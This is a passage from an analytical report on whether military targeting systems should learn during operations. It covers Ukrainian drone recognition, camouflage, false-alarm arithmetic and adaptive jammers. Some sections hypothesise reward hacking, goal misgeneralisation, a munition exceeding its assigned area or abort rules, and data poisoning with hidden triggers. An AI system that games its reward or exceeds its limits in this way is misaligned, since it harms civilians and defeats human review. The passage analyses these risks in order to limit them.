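# Should military targeting systems learn new methods of attack during operations? Cases, arguments and ways to limit what they may learn

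## What a targeting system can learn, and when

A military targeting system uses sensors and software to find objects, compare them with a description of what its users want to attack, and then either show the result to a person or direct a weapon at the object. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement, entered service in 1980 (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Machine learning is a newer addition. Older automatic systems follow "if-then" rules that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a learning system extracts patterns from data and uses them to improve its own performance. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua 2020) puts this difference at the centre of the legal problem.

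Software that learns can keep changing after an armed force deploys it. A drone might get better at recognising a vehicle it is authorised to attack. It might also develop a way of attacking that vehicle that nobody has planned, tested or shown to a lawyer. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether to allow the second kind of change, partly because they call both kinds "learning".

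### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the measured frequency of a radio signal, into output numbers, such as a score between 0 and 1 for "radar vehicle". Its parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how much each feature of the input counts. Image models commonly have millions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand.

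Training sets them, by running the same loop many times. The training software passes an example through the model and measures how wrong the output was. It then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would have made the error smaller, and moves each parameter a little way in that direction:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the error)

If a parameter is 0.50, the slope there is 2 and the step size is 0.01, a parameter update changes it to 0.48. A single update rarely has a noticeable effect, but thousands of them can change what the system does. An engineer who compares the parameters before and after learns almost nothing about which vehicles the system will now attack, so someone has to test the system to find out.

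The kinds of learning differ in where the error signal comes from. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) defines supervised learning as training on examples that each come with the correct answer, or label, such as "tank" or "tractor" for an image. Unsupervised learning is used to look for structure in data without labels. Developers usually hold back part of the data as a test set, and the model's score on those unseen examples is their main evidence that it works. That score applies only to the version they tested, and every later update produces a new, untested version.

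In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error, without correct answers to copy. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Hua's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its predecessor trained first on thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero played only against itself and quickly became far stronger than human players. The designers specified what counted as winning but not how to win. This is why reinforcement learning can produce solutions that no human had thought of and that are hard to predict.

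Recognition is usually taught by supervised learning, and reinforcement learning is more likely to produce new tactics. But supervised learning can also teach a system how to act, as when a model learns to fly from recordings of human pilots.

Learning from labels and learning from rewards both run short of feedback once a system is used in war. Labels have to come from someone who knows the right answer. Without such a person, the system can only treat its own confident guesses as correct, which may make it more confident in its mistakes. Learning from rewards requires a reliable sign that an attack succeeded, and a distant explosion is weak evidence of that.

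### Before use, between missions, or in the field

A system that uses reinforcement learning can keep learning during operations, but it doesn't have to. Hua describes the method as merging training with use, so that the machine learns "on the job". AlphaGo Zero, however, learned from games against itself, and engineers can switch off the updates before a system faces an opponent.

There are three arrangements for when a targeting system can learn. A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters cannot change while it is in use. In retraining between missions, people collect data from use, then train, test and release a new version. In field learning, which papers also call *in situ* or online learning, the system's behaviour changes in response to data it gathers while in use, without a human releasing each change.

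Colijn and Podar describe how a frozen model loses accuracy as conditions change, because its training data no longer match what the sensors detect. Their military example is a change of uniforms, and an enemy has every reason to make such changes on purpose. Retraining restores accuracy after some delay. Learning in the field is meant to avoid that delay by updating the model without a person to test and release each new version.

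The speed of updates is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is retrained between missions or learns in the field. A team that retrains a model overnight, tests it and sends it out at dawn is retraining between missions, while a system that installs its own update once a month is learning in the field. A harder case is an officer who approves every new version without reading the test results, because the process is formally retraining but it is hard to say what the officer adds.

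A system with fixed parameters may still keep a memory, such as a record of the signals it has detected today, and change its behaviour based on what is in it. If the memory only records where a vehicle was a minute ago, few people would call that learning. But if it records which approaches succeeded, and the system uses that record to choose its next approach, then its behaviour has changed through experience without any change to its parameters. A rule that forbade only parameter updates would not cover this.

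### Autonomy is a separate property

A weapon can be autonomous without being able to learn, though public argument tends to treat autonomy and learning as the same thing. The base definition in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) covers any machine-based weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. It does not mention learning. The standard definition from which they start already includes anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar signals), missile interceptors and even the landmine, which cannot learn. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, takes the same view. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that strike without further human intervention and notes that they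 "may, but need not" rely on artificial intelligence.

A targeting system can also learn without being an autonomous weapon. Decision-support systems sift intelligence and suggest courses of action, sometimes including targets, but leave the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that developers now train many of these systems on large bodies of data and can retrain them as conditions change. Artificial intelligence inside a weapon does not by itself make the weapon autonomous in the relevant sense. The ICRC gives the example of software that handles only navigation or surveillance.

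Lundgren and Wood keep learning out of the base definition of autonomous weapons because including it would condemn the whole class before the debate had started. They think a weapon that can alter its own program in real time "almost certainly" cannot go through the testing that lawful use requires. They want learning to be an optional term in narrower definitions, partly so that regulators can single out systems that would probably be illegal and that, in their view, merit a ban in advance.

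That verdict is convincing for a weapon that can rewrite anything about itself, but less so for one that may adjust only its correction for wind, within limits that a test team can cover fully. Lundgren and Wood themselves insist that people should specify autonomy separately for each function in the military sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, because autonomy in tracking raises different worries from autonomy in engagement. People should specify learning in the same way, using a learning scope, which is a list of the things a system may update while in use, with bounds on each.

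### Three rules of war

What belongs on such a list depends partly on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and contains three rules that apply to every attack.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some objects, such as military radars, qualify by their nature, but a hotel that houses troops for a week qualifies only through its use and can quickly stop qualifying.

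The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if its planners may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The test is what they could expect beforehand, so the result depends on where and when the strike will fall.

The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm.

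There is disagreement about when people must judge whether an autonomous weapon's strikes are lawful, since the user does not know which object will trigger a strike. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge, at activation, whether every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and period would be lawful. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it at activation, and the machine performs part of the verification. Learning in the field causes a problem on either view. If the ICRC is right, the user's judgment no longer covers the system in use after an update. If Sari is right, the component that performs part of the verification is no longer the one the user had grounds to rely on.

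### Five things an update can change

| What the update changes | Meaning | What stays as humans set it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of an authorised target | How well the system tells whether an object fits the target profile | The profile, the method and the limits |
| The target profile | The description, in sensor terms, of what the system may treat as a target | The method and the limits |
| Execution within an approved method | Aim, steering and other fine control | The target, the tactic, the timing and the weapon |
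| The method of attack | The tactic, the sequence of actions, the timing, or the choice of weapon or effect | The target and the limits |
| The constraints or the goal | The limits on area, duration, target types and number of engagements, or what counts as success | Nothing that one can rely on |

A loitering munition authorised to attack mobile air-defence radars shows the differences. It is a drone that waits over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli-made Harpy is a real weapon of roughly this type. By its manufacturer's account, which Sari summarises, the Harpy flies to an area that its users chose before launch, circles, and listens for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of known hostile systems and dives on the source if the two match. If the radar stops emitting, the weapon aborts the attack. People decided in advance that hostile air-defence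 radars are military objectives, put together the library, and set how certain a match must be. The weapon autonomously applies those decisions to the emitter it finds, without changing the library.

Now suppose a successor also carries a camera and learned models, and its makers allow updates in use. A munition that destroys itself in the attack cannot learn from the result, so something else would have to record the outcome and send an update to the munitions still in the air or on the ground. A single bad update could therefore reach all of them.

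The mildest kind of update improves the system's recognition of targets it is already authorised to attack. For example, the system may learn to recognise an authorised type of radar vehicle despite dust or an unusual viewing angle. This does not change what the system may attack, and a test team can check the improvement against labelled images. If done well, the update supports the legal principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

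A change to the target profile can look like an improvement in recognition. Suppose a certain truck nearly always parks beside the radar, so that its presence is useful evidence of a radar nearby. If updates strengthen that association enough, the truck alone will produce a match and the system will attack trucks. Lowering the certainty required for a match can also look like an improvement. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are authorised radars. With a strict threshold, the system matches 8 of the radars and 1 other vehicle. With a looser one, it matches 9 radars and 10 other vehicles. Someone who counted only the radars would report an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent, although the share of wrong matches had risen from one in nine to more than half. Sari lists the required certainty among the things that people fix in advance, and the risk of this mistake is a good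 reason to keep it there.

Execution concerns what happens after a match. For example, an update might improve how a diving munition corrects for crosswind, without changing the target, tactic or weapon. More accurate strikes will usually do less damage nearby, and the outer limits of the correction are easy to write down.

Learning a new method of attack raises a different problem. Suppose the system is rewarded for hits, and its updates lead it to wait until a vehicle has parked, because parked vehicles are easier to hit. No one programmed this delay. The target is still lawful and the system recognises it as well as before, but crews in this country park in villages. The person who weighed the likely civilian harm assumed the attacks would happen on open ground, so that judgement no longer applies. An update can therefore leave distinction unaffected and still undermine proportionality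 and precautions, which is the main reason a limit on what the system may *attack* cannot replace a limit on *how* it may attack.

The most fundamental changes are to constraints or goals. The munition might search beyond its assigned area because there are more radars there. It might abort less often if aborted attacks earn no reward and the abort rule is in the part of the software that learns. A system can also depart from its intended goal without anybody rewriting that goal. Colijn and Podar describe reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. They imagine a system that must reduce the sound of gunfire and ends up attacking construction sites and fireworks. For the radar-hunting munition, an obvious measure of success is that emissions stop, but a crew that switches its radar off for an hour satisfies that measure completely.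 Colijn and Podar also describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that did well in training pursues a different objective in new surroundings. In their example, a surveillance drone built to track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. Both of their scenarios are hypothetical, and they illustrate how such failures could happen without establishing how often they would.

### Where the line between "what" and "how" blurs

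In simpler cases, testers can check what an update changed by playing the same recorded scenes through the system before and after it. If the list of objects the system would attack has changed, the update affected what counts as a target in practice, as when the system gets better at recognizing a dusty radar. If the list is the same but the actions differ, the update affected how the system attacks, as when it corrects better for crosswind. The check works best when the designers built recognition and control as separate components, because they can then let one learn and freeze the other.

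Some designs use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The same parameters then handle both target recognition and steering, and no one can identify the part that holds the target profile. An update meant to improve recognition may also change the flight path.

Even with separate components, how well a munition recognises a target depends partly on how it moves. It can often recognise a vehicle better by circling lower or waiting for the vehicle to turn. If it learns to do so, it also changes the timing and sequence of its actions, which are part of the method of attack. Whether circling lower is a problem depends on how it affects people on the ground and how much time it leaves for a human to intervene.

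Sari discusses target recognition in a guided bomb called the SPICE-250. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says that the weapon uses deep learning (many-layered networks that find their own features in raw data) to learn the characteristics of a target type. Whereas the Harpy confirms a radar by the emission that makes it a radar, the SPICE-250 uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. Sari argues that if such a system also adjusted those features or its certainty threshold by itself, the line between applying a legal classification and remaking one would blur. However, Rafael's description places the learning before the strike, which is compatible with a model that does not change in flight.

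The line between execution and method also blurs because small changes add up. An update that shifts a munition's angle of approach by one degree counts as fine control. After forty such shifts the same way, the munition approaches from a direction its reviewers never considered, perhaps over a town, though no single update changed the method. Lawyers have tried to draw the line by separating optimisation from new behaviour, and diplomats in Geneva have negotiated wording on systems that learn in real time. Whatever wording they choose, a check that compares each version only with the previous one will pass all forty updates. The check has to compare each version with the last one that people approved.

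## Drones in Ukraine: learning what a target looks like

The drones that Ukraine and Russia fit with machine vision are the main real-world example of targeting systems that get better at recognising targets. Nearly all of this learning happens on the ground between missions, when people collect footage from the front, label it, train a new model and load it onto the next drones. Nobody has publicly documented a fielded drone on either side that updates its recognition model in flight.

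### Who collects and labels the footage

The fullest public account is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in early 2025 after dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. In 2022, volunteers who later became the Avengers team inside Ukraine's Ministry of Defence began with video from fixed cameras along main roads. They annotated it by hand and trained models to recognise passing Russian vehicles. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, their columns stopped passing the cameras, and the footage and the models trained on it lost much of their use. The team moved on to drone video, in which vehicles vary far more in size, angle and sharpness.

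The ministry didn't have enough people to label all this, so volunteers and private companies labelled part of it under common rules on matters such as image resolution and season. The team also built a validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a model that detects a particular Russian tank, for example, the set includes the tank in other colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net. Small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

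By August 2026 the collection had grown to 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's battlefield information system, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports more than two million hours of raw footage, with over five terabytes added every day. Outside developers send their training code to a secure ministry platform, which trains the model there without giving them copies of the data, an official told UNITED24 Media in *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, concentrates on aerial targets such as the Shahed attack drone. Its data was recorded in varied weather, at different times of day and with both visual and thermal sensors, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are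 already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

Some training bypasses the ministry altogether. CSIS found that companies also use footage from their own operations, or open-source material from social media.

Neither the ministry nor the manufacturers seem to have published how often they update drone recognition models, and CSIS mentions only continuous upgrades and frequent retraining. The closest figure comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of weapon appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough audio of it for training, and then upgrades all the stations remotely. That figure is a rough guide at best, because a listening post is easier to update than a drone in a trench.

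### What runs on the drone

The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a drone module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. In a demonstration that CSIS watched, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. One algorithm then tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. CSIS reports that this sort of autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, mostly because jamming and unsteady hands matter less.

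By 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Smart weapons*, which adds that a human operator makes the final decision on targets. The ministry's description of the Avengers data is harder to reconcile with that. The ministry lists, among the most common uses of models trained on the data, an unmanned system that enters a designated area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". This wording does not make clear whether the human decision is the choice of area and target type or whether somebody still confirms each strike.

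Russia's V2U loitering munition carries an Nvidia computing module and, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, searches for and selects targets by itself (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Ukrainian technicians found no components for operator control in the examples they examined, CSIS reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

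But the V2U's autonomy is not evidence that it learns, because a drone can select its own target with a frozen model. The Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), found that drones with machine learning carried out pre-trained tasks, and that people had to modify and retrain the model for new environments. One passage in CSIS's study describes machine learning as allowing a system "to learn from each operation", partly through reinforcement learning. However, it names no system that does this, and a few lines later it limits actual use in Ukraine to basic object recognition and tracking. Armies keep secrets, so the lack of documentation does not prove that no drone learns during operations. There are also practical reasons to think they don't, since most of these drones destroy themselves on arrival and one without a radio link cannot report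 what it saw.

In a narrow sense, the drones do learn in flight what a particular target looks like. The Institute for the Study of War describes machine vision as memorising an image of the target so that the drone can follow it. This memory lasts only as long as the drone. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Outsiders can't tell from the video what went wrong. Trackers that keep refreshing their stored image are known to drift, which means that each refresh lets in a little more background until the tracker is following the background. If that happened here, the Lancet made many small updates in a few seconds, and nobody compared the latest image with the one the operator had approved.

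### Why recognition goes out of date

In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks with white stripes over their dark green paint, including on the wheels and tyres. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and at least two patterns, one like a zebra and one of swirling leaves. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), Todd Humphreys says the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the classifier learned from. Developers can fix this by retraining the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but the Russians can then change the pattern.

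A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adapt to it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). It is unclear how well the stripes work. Paint does nothing against thermal cameras, as UNITED24 Media noted in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, and no one has published a count of the trucks it has saved.

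Camouflage is one of several reasons why the images a targeting system must interpret keep changing. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. New types of drone and vehicle arrive, snow covers green ground, and the front moves, as the Avengers team found with its roadside cameras.

Drones learning in the field would lack labels. A drone that fails to recognise a striped truck gets no signal that it has missed one. The slow steps are collecting and labelling images from many flights, and moving the training onto the drone would shorten neither.

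### The 2021 Air Force trial, and what has improved

An American trial showed early on how badly target recognition can fail outside its training conditions. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well in ideal conditions. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the developers had trained the program to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at a slant. When testers used it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent.

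The model's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives at 90 per cent confidence are correct, but here about 25 were. A rule such as "strike only above 85 per cent" would have let the errors through, because a confidence threshold works only when the model's confidence is well calibrated.

This was one experiment with a narrowly trained model, so it is weak evidence of what a good model could do even then. The obvious remedy was more varied data, and Ukraine now has that on a scale nobody had in 2021. Its recognition systems work and have many users. CSIS reports that recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. According to the ministry, the Avengers system detects 70 per cent of enemy equipment in live video and takes 2.2 seconds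 per item.

The kind of failure Simpson described persists. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Humphreys still expects that a network may fail to identify its first zebra-striped truck. More data has expanded the conditions in which recognition works, but the drone still can't detect when it is outside them. Neither the ministry nor the manufacturers appear to have published figures on the confidence their models assign to wrong identifications.

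### Hughes's argument against deep-learning recognition

Because of weaknesses like these, the legal scholar Joshua Hughes argued in the 2018 *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless developers can make the software interpret context and show how it reaches its answers. He reasoned that such software cannot interpret context and that people find it nearly impossible to follow how it reaches an answer, so it can appear to work as intended when it doesn't. Operators, commanders and weapons reviewers then cannot properly carry out their legal duties. Hughes accepted that lawful uses exist in some very narrow circumstances.

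The point about false appearances holds up well. The Air Force program was a model that seemed to work until somebody moved the camera.

The point about context matters more for some targets than for others. A Shahed in flight has no crew and no civilian use, so there is little context to miss, apart from the possibility that the object is something else. Context matters more for the targets of ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on for strike drones. Its developers trained it on open-source data, and CSIS lists infantry, civilian cars and minivans among the things it can identify. A minivan is a military objective only if someone is using it as one, which is rarely visible from above, and a soldier who is surrendering looks much like one who isn't. For such targets, Hughes is right about any weapon that chooses by itself. The objection doesn't apply to most Ukrainian drones, because a pilot has looked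 at the target first, but it does apply to the V2U.

The demand for explanation is the weakest part. People rely on many machines they don't understand. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) make the more modest demand that the user know what will trigger force, much as a driver must know what the pedals do without understanding the engine. Demanding tests can provide much of that knowledge. An explanation helps only someone with time to read it. The head of the ministry's AI centre told UNITED24 Media that explainable AI is "essential", and that may well be true for an officer at a desk weighing a recommendation, but it doesn't help once the drone has lost its link.

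However, each update removes the assurance that testing gave until someone repeats the tests. So Hughes's argument is too strong as a case against every frozen network, but rather persuasive against a network that keeps learning after release.

### How a small rise in false alarms spoils a good detector

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, 20 of which are real targets. The model detects 98 per cent of the targets and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 980 objects as targets. An update then raises that false-alarm rate to 3 per cent.

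| Version | Real targets detected | False alarms | Share of detections that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update (1% false alarms) | 19.6 | 9.8 | 67% |
| After the update (3% false alarms) | 19.6 | 29.4 | 40% |
| After the update, if it also found every target | 20 | 29.4 | 40% |

The share of detections that are real targets has fallen from two in three to two in five, although the model finds exactly as many targets as before. In the last row, even finding every target barely changes the result, because there are only 20 targets and 980 other objects that the model can mistake for one.

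The update does more damage when targets are rarer. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were real targets, the same update would lower the share of detections that are correct only from 96 to 89 per cent. A version that did well over a stretch of front crowded with targets could therefore do much worse over a supply road with ordinary traffic, even with no further change to the model.

Even careful engineers who retrain a model on thousands of images of striped army trucks may end up with one that also marks striped delivery trucks as targets.

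No one can check for this using the public figures. The ministry gives a detection rate of 70 per cent but no false-alarm rate. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, which could mean either that 1.6 per cent of its alerts are false, which would be excellent, or that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds trigger an alert. The second would mean a great many false alerts, because Zvook's microphones pick up cars, birds and people all day.

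When a pilot confirms each target, the extra false alarms first take up the pilot's attention. They may do more harm later, because a pilot who learned to trust the old version has no obvious reason to trust the new one less when the screen and the boxes around the targets look the same. When the drone strikes without confirmation, each false alarm could lead to an attack on the wrong object. The update creates these risks without changing the tactic, the timing or the weapon, so learning about targets can be unsafe even when the method of attack stays the same. A rule that permitted any improvement in recognition would permit this update.

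### Poisoned and staged data

The errors so far have been accidental, but an enemy can also cause them by getting misleading examples into the data a model learns from, which engineers call data poisoning. Somebody with access to the data might change labels, or an army that knows its opponent trains on battlefield video might stage scenes for the cameras. The aim might be to make the model overlook a certain kind of vehicle or waste munitions on worthless objects. The worst version is a model that behaves normally except when a particular pattern appears, because it will pass ordinary tests unless they happen to include that pattern.

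The Ukrainian system has some protection against false footage. The ministry takes most of its frames from its own combat system, and it screens companies for Russian owners, managers and business ties. Human labellers can catch crude fakes. But securing the platform against leaks does not by itself keep out false footage, and a decoy that fools a drone pilot may also fool a labeller.

Data from elsewhere is more exposed to tampering. Anyone can post a video on social media. An American company is selling labelled Ukrainian drone footage, and its representative would not say where the footage came from, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026). A buyer therefore cannot trace a suspicious clip back to the unit that filmed it, though this is not evidence that anyone has tampered with the footage.

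One poisoned dataset used for retraining on the ground can spoil every drone that receives the new model, but before release, people can inspect the data, test the model and go back to the previous version. A drone that learned in the field from its own guesses would give the enemy a more direct way to corrupt its model, because whatever the enemy put in front of the camera would become training data, and no labeller would see it before the next strike.

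## Jammers and cyber agents that work out attacks in the field

Ukrainian drones get their new models from people on the ground. Since 2010, American engineers have been trying to build jammers that work out new attacks during a mission. A NATO research group has designed a cyber-defence program that could do much the same inside a military computer.

A jammer is a transmitter that stops someone else's receiver from working. It can overpower a radio message or confuse the echoes that a radar receives from its own pulses. The method of attack is the signal the jammer sends, including its frequency, timing and shape. A jammer that devises a new signal has therefore found a new method of attack, even if people chose the target long before.

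### Why the laboratory became too slow

Jammers have traditionally worked from a library of known enemy signals, each paired with a response that specialists prepared in advance. Paul Tilghman, who managed several American research programs in this field, calls this a rigid playbook in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*. This approach made sense when a radar's hardware fixed how the radar behaved. Newer radars and radios have a digital core, so their users can change the signal in software, and the jammer's library may contain nothing like the new signal.

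During the Cold War, countering an unfamiliar signal could take weeks to months, because someone had to send the signal to a laboratory, devise a fix and send the fix back to the field (Breaking Defense, 2025). The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing used to issue updates every quarter but can now update more than 30 systems for new threats within three hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*.

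Three hours is still too long for an aircraft under threat. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study of how the Air Force reprograms its equipment, concludes that systems must adapt within seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats. For example, an enemy might keep a radar mode secret until war begins, and an aircrew might first encounter it when a missile is already on its way. The engineer Karen Haigh warns in *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026) that a rare mode may be lethal before anyone has observed it several times.

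So the argument from speed is good only for signals that change faster than people can release an update. In Ukraine, both sides reportedly change their approach to the radio spectrum every week, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Reveals ‘Pulsar’ family of AI-Learning Electronic Warfare Systems*. A team that can release an update in three hours can keep up with weekly changes.

A jammer can also respond to an unfamiliar signal without learning. A frozen model trained on many signals may produce a workable response to a new one, much as a frozen image model can recognise a tank that was not in its training data. Learning helps when that first response fails and the jammer needs a better one.

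### How a jammer learns during a mission

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, launched Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) in July 2010. DARPA wanted a jammer that would learn to counter new radio threats in the field, without waiting for laboratory technicians, according to *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2010). The threats included battlefield radios and the mobile phones insurgents used to set off roadside bombs. DARPA also wanted jammers to share information over a network, so that performance would improve with each one added.

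A companion program, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), followed two years later and applied the same idea to radars. According to DARPA, the system isolates an unknown radar signal from the hostile, friendly and neutral signals around it and deduces what threat the radar poses. It then generates and transmits a countermeasure, and assesses the effect by observing how the radar behaves.

The last step makes learning possible, because the software can compare the effect it expected with the effect it observed. Real systems are complicated and mostly secret, but a simple version shows the principle. Suppose a jammer has two possible responses to an unfamiliar radio, A and B, and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each, meaning an even chance of success. After each attempt, the software records 1 for an apparent success or 0 for an apparent failure, and corrects its estimate:

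new estimate = old estimate + step size × (result − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.2, one failure lowers the estimate for A to 0.4, and one success raises the estimate for B to 0.6. The software then transmits B more often but still tries A occasionally in case its failure was bad luck. This is a basic form of reinforcement learning, with the apparent effect on the enemy as the reward.

Haigh estimates that a real jammer has more than 1,000 controllable settings for each transceiver (a combined transmitter and receiver). Even if each setting had only two positions, there would be about 10³⁰¹ combinations. A search through them may well find an effective one that no specialist had considered, but there are too many for any test team to check beforehand.

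Haigh proposes testing the learning process instead of the finished model, since the model will change after release. Testers would measure, for example, how much data the system needs, how quickly it learns and how well it copes with surprises. These measurements are useful, but a jammer could do well on all of them and still settle on a signal that nobody would have approved. A good score shows that the system reliably finds effective responses, but a reviewer also needs to know what else those responses affect.

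Hardware also limits what these systems can learn in the field. Deep networks can't learn from a single example during a mission, so Haigh suggests training the network beforehand, freezing nearly all of it and retraining only the last layer in use. This leaves far fewer parameters to monitor. However, the last layer of a recognition network turns features into categories such as "hostile radar" or "civilian radio", so even this small update could change what the system treats as a target.

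### What the tests showed, and what forces use now

In June 2016, Lockheed Martin announced that it had flown BLADE's software on a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reports that the team collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links during the flights, and that the system sensed, characterised and jammed wireless threats that adapted to interference. The company said the system countered such threats "in minutes, not months", according to Intelligence Community News' *Lockheed Martin demonstrates adaptive communications jamming*.

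ARC's public results come from BAE Systems, one of its contractors. Its program manager told Shephard Media that the team had characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where the simulated threat reacts to the jamming. DARPA then added $13.3 million to the contract in November 2016, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). The next phase was to test the technology against the most advanced radars in the American inventory.

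These tests are good evidence that the whole loop can run on an aircraft. They are much weaker evidence about how well it runs, because the companies announced no success rate, count of wrong classifications or measurement of interference with other users of the spectrum. They also did not say how often the jammer classified a failed jamming attempt as a success.

Tilghman expected the technology to be available in five to ten years. BLADE is now complete, and DARPA keeps its *BLADE* page only for reference. By December 2025, armed forces had deployed some learning tools for testing and evaluation, but full operational use "has not happened yet", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025).

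The clearest successor in a major program is an upgrade to the US Navy's EA-18G Growler, a jet that jams enemy radars and communications. The upgrade includes Reactive Electronic Attack Measures, which use machine learning against what the Navy calls "agile, adaptive, and unknown hostile radars" (Janes, *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack*, 2025). In March 2026, Boeing received a $60.1 million order for the first phase, which it should finish by February 2029 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet*, 2026). The Navy has not said whether the model will keep learning in flight or use fixed parameters against unknown radars.

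Anduril, an American defence company, makes a family of jammers called Pulsar that was already in use in two combat zones when the company revealed it in May 2024. An Anduril executive told Inside Unmanned Systems that the company identifies new threats, builds countermeasures and gets them back onto the jammers in "hours or days or weeks". Each jammer can process data by itself before sending its findings to the others. Army Recognition's *U.S. Anduril Reveals Pulsar Electronic Warfare System for 360 Anti-Drone Defense* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which one unit records a new signal and the whole fleet receives the countermeasure. The company's public descriptions don't make clear whether a person tests and releases each countermeasure, which would make Pulsar a fast case of retraining between missions, or the network distributes countermeasures by itself, which would mean that Pulsar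 learns in the field.

More recent demonstrations show considerable autonomy, which is easy to mistake for learning. In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) and the software company Shield AI announced a flight test in which drones detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. The software on one drone also rerouted the drones behind it through a safe area. The companies did not claim that anything on board learned during the flight.

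### Three settings for a cyber-defence agent

A jammer has a crew or a headquarters, but the NATO research group was concerned with computers that might have neither, such as those in a military vehicle or drone whose communications the enemy has jammed. If enemy software gets into such a computer, a cyber expert is unlikely to be on board, and nobody can reach the computer remotely. The group proposed an autonomous agent, a program that would run on the computer, find the enemy software and remove or weaken it.

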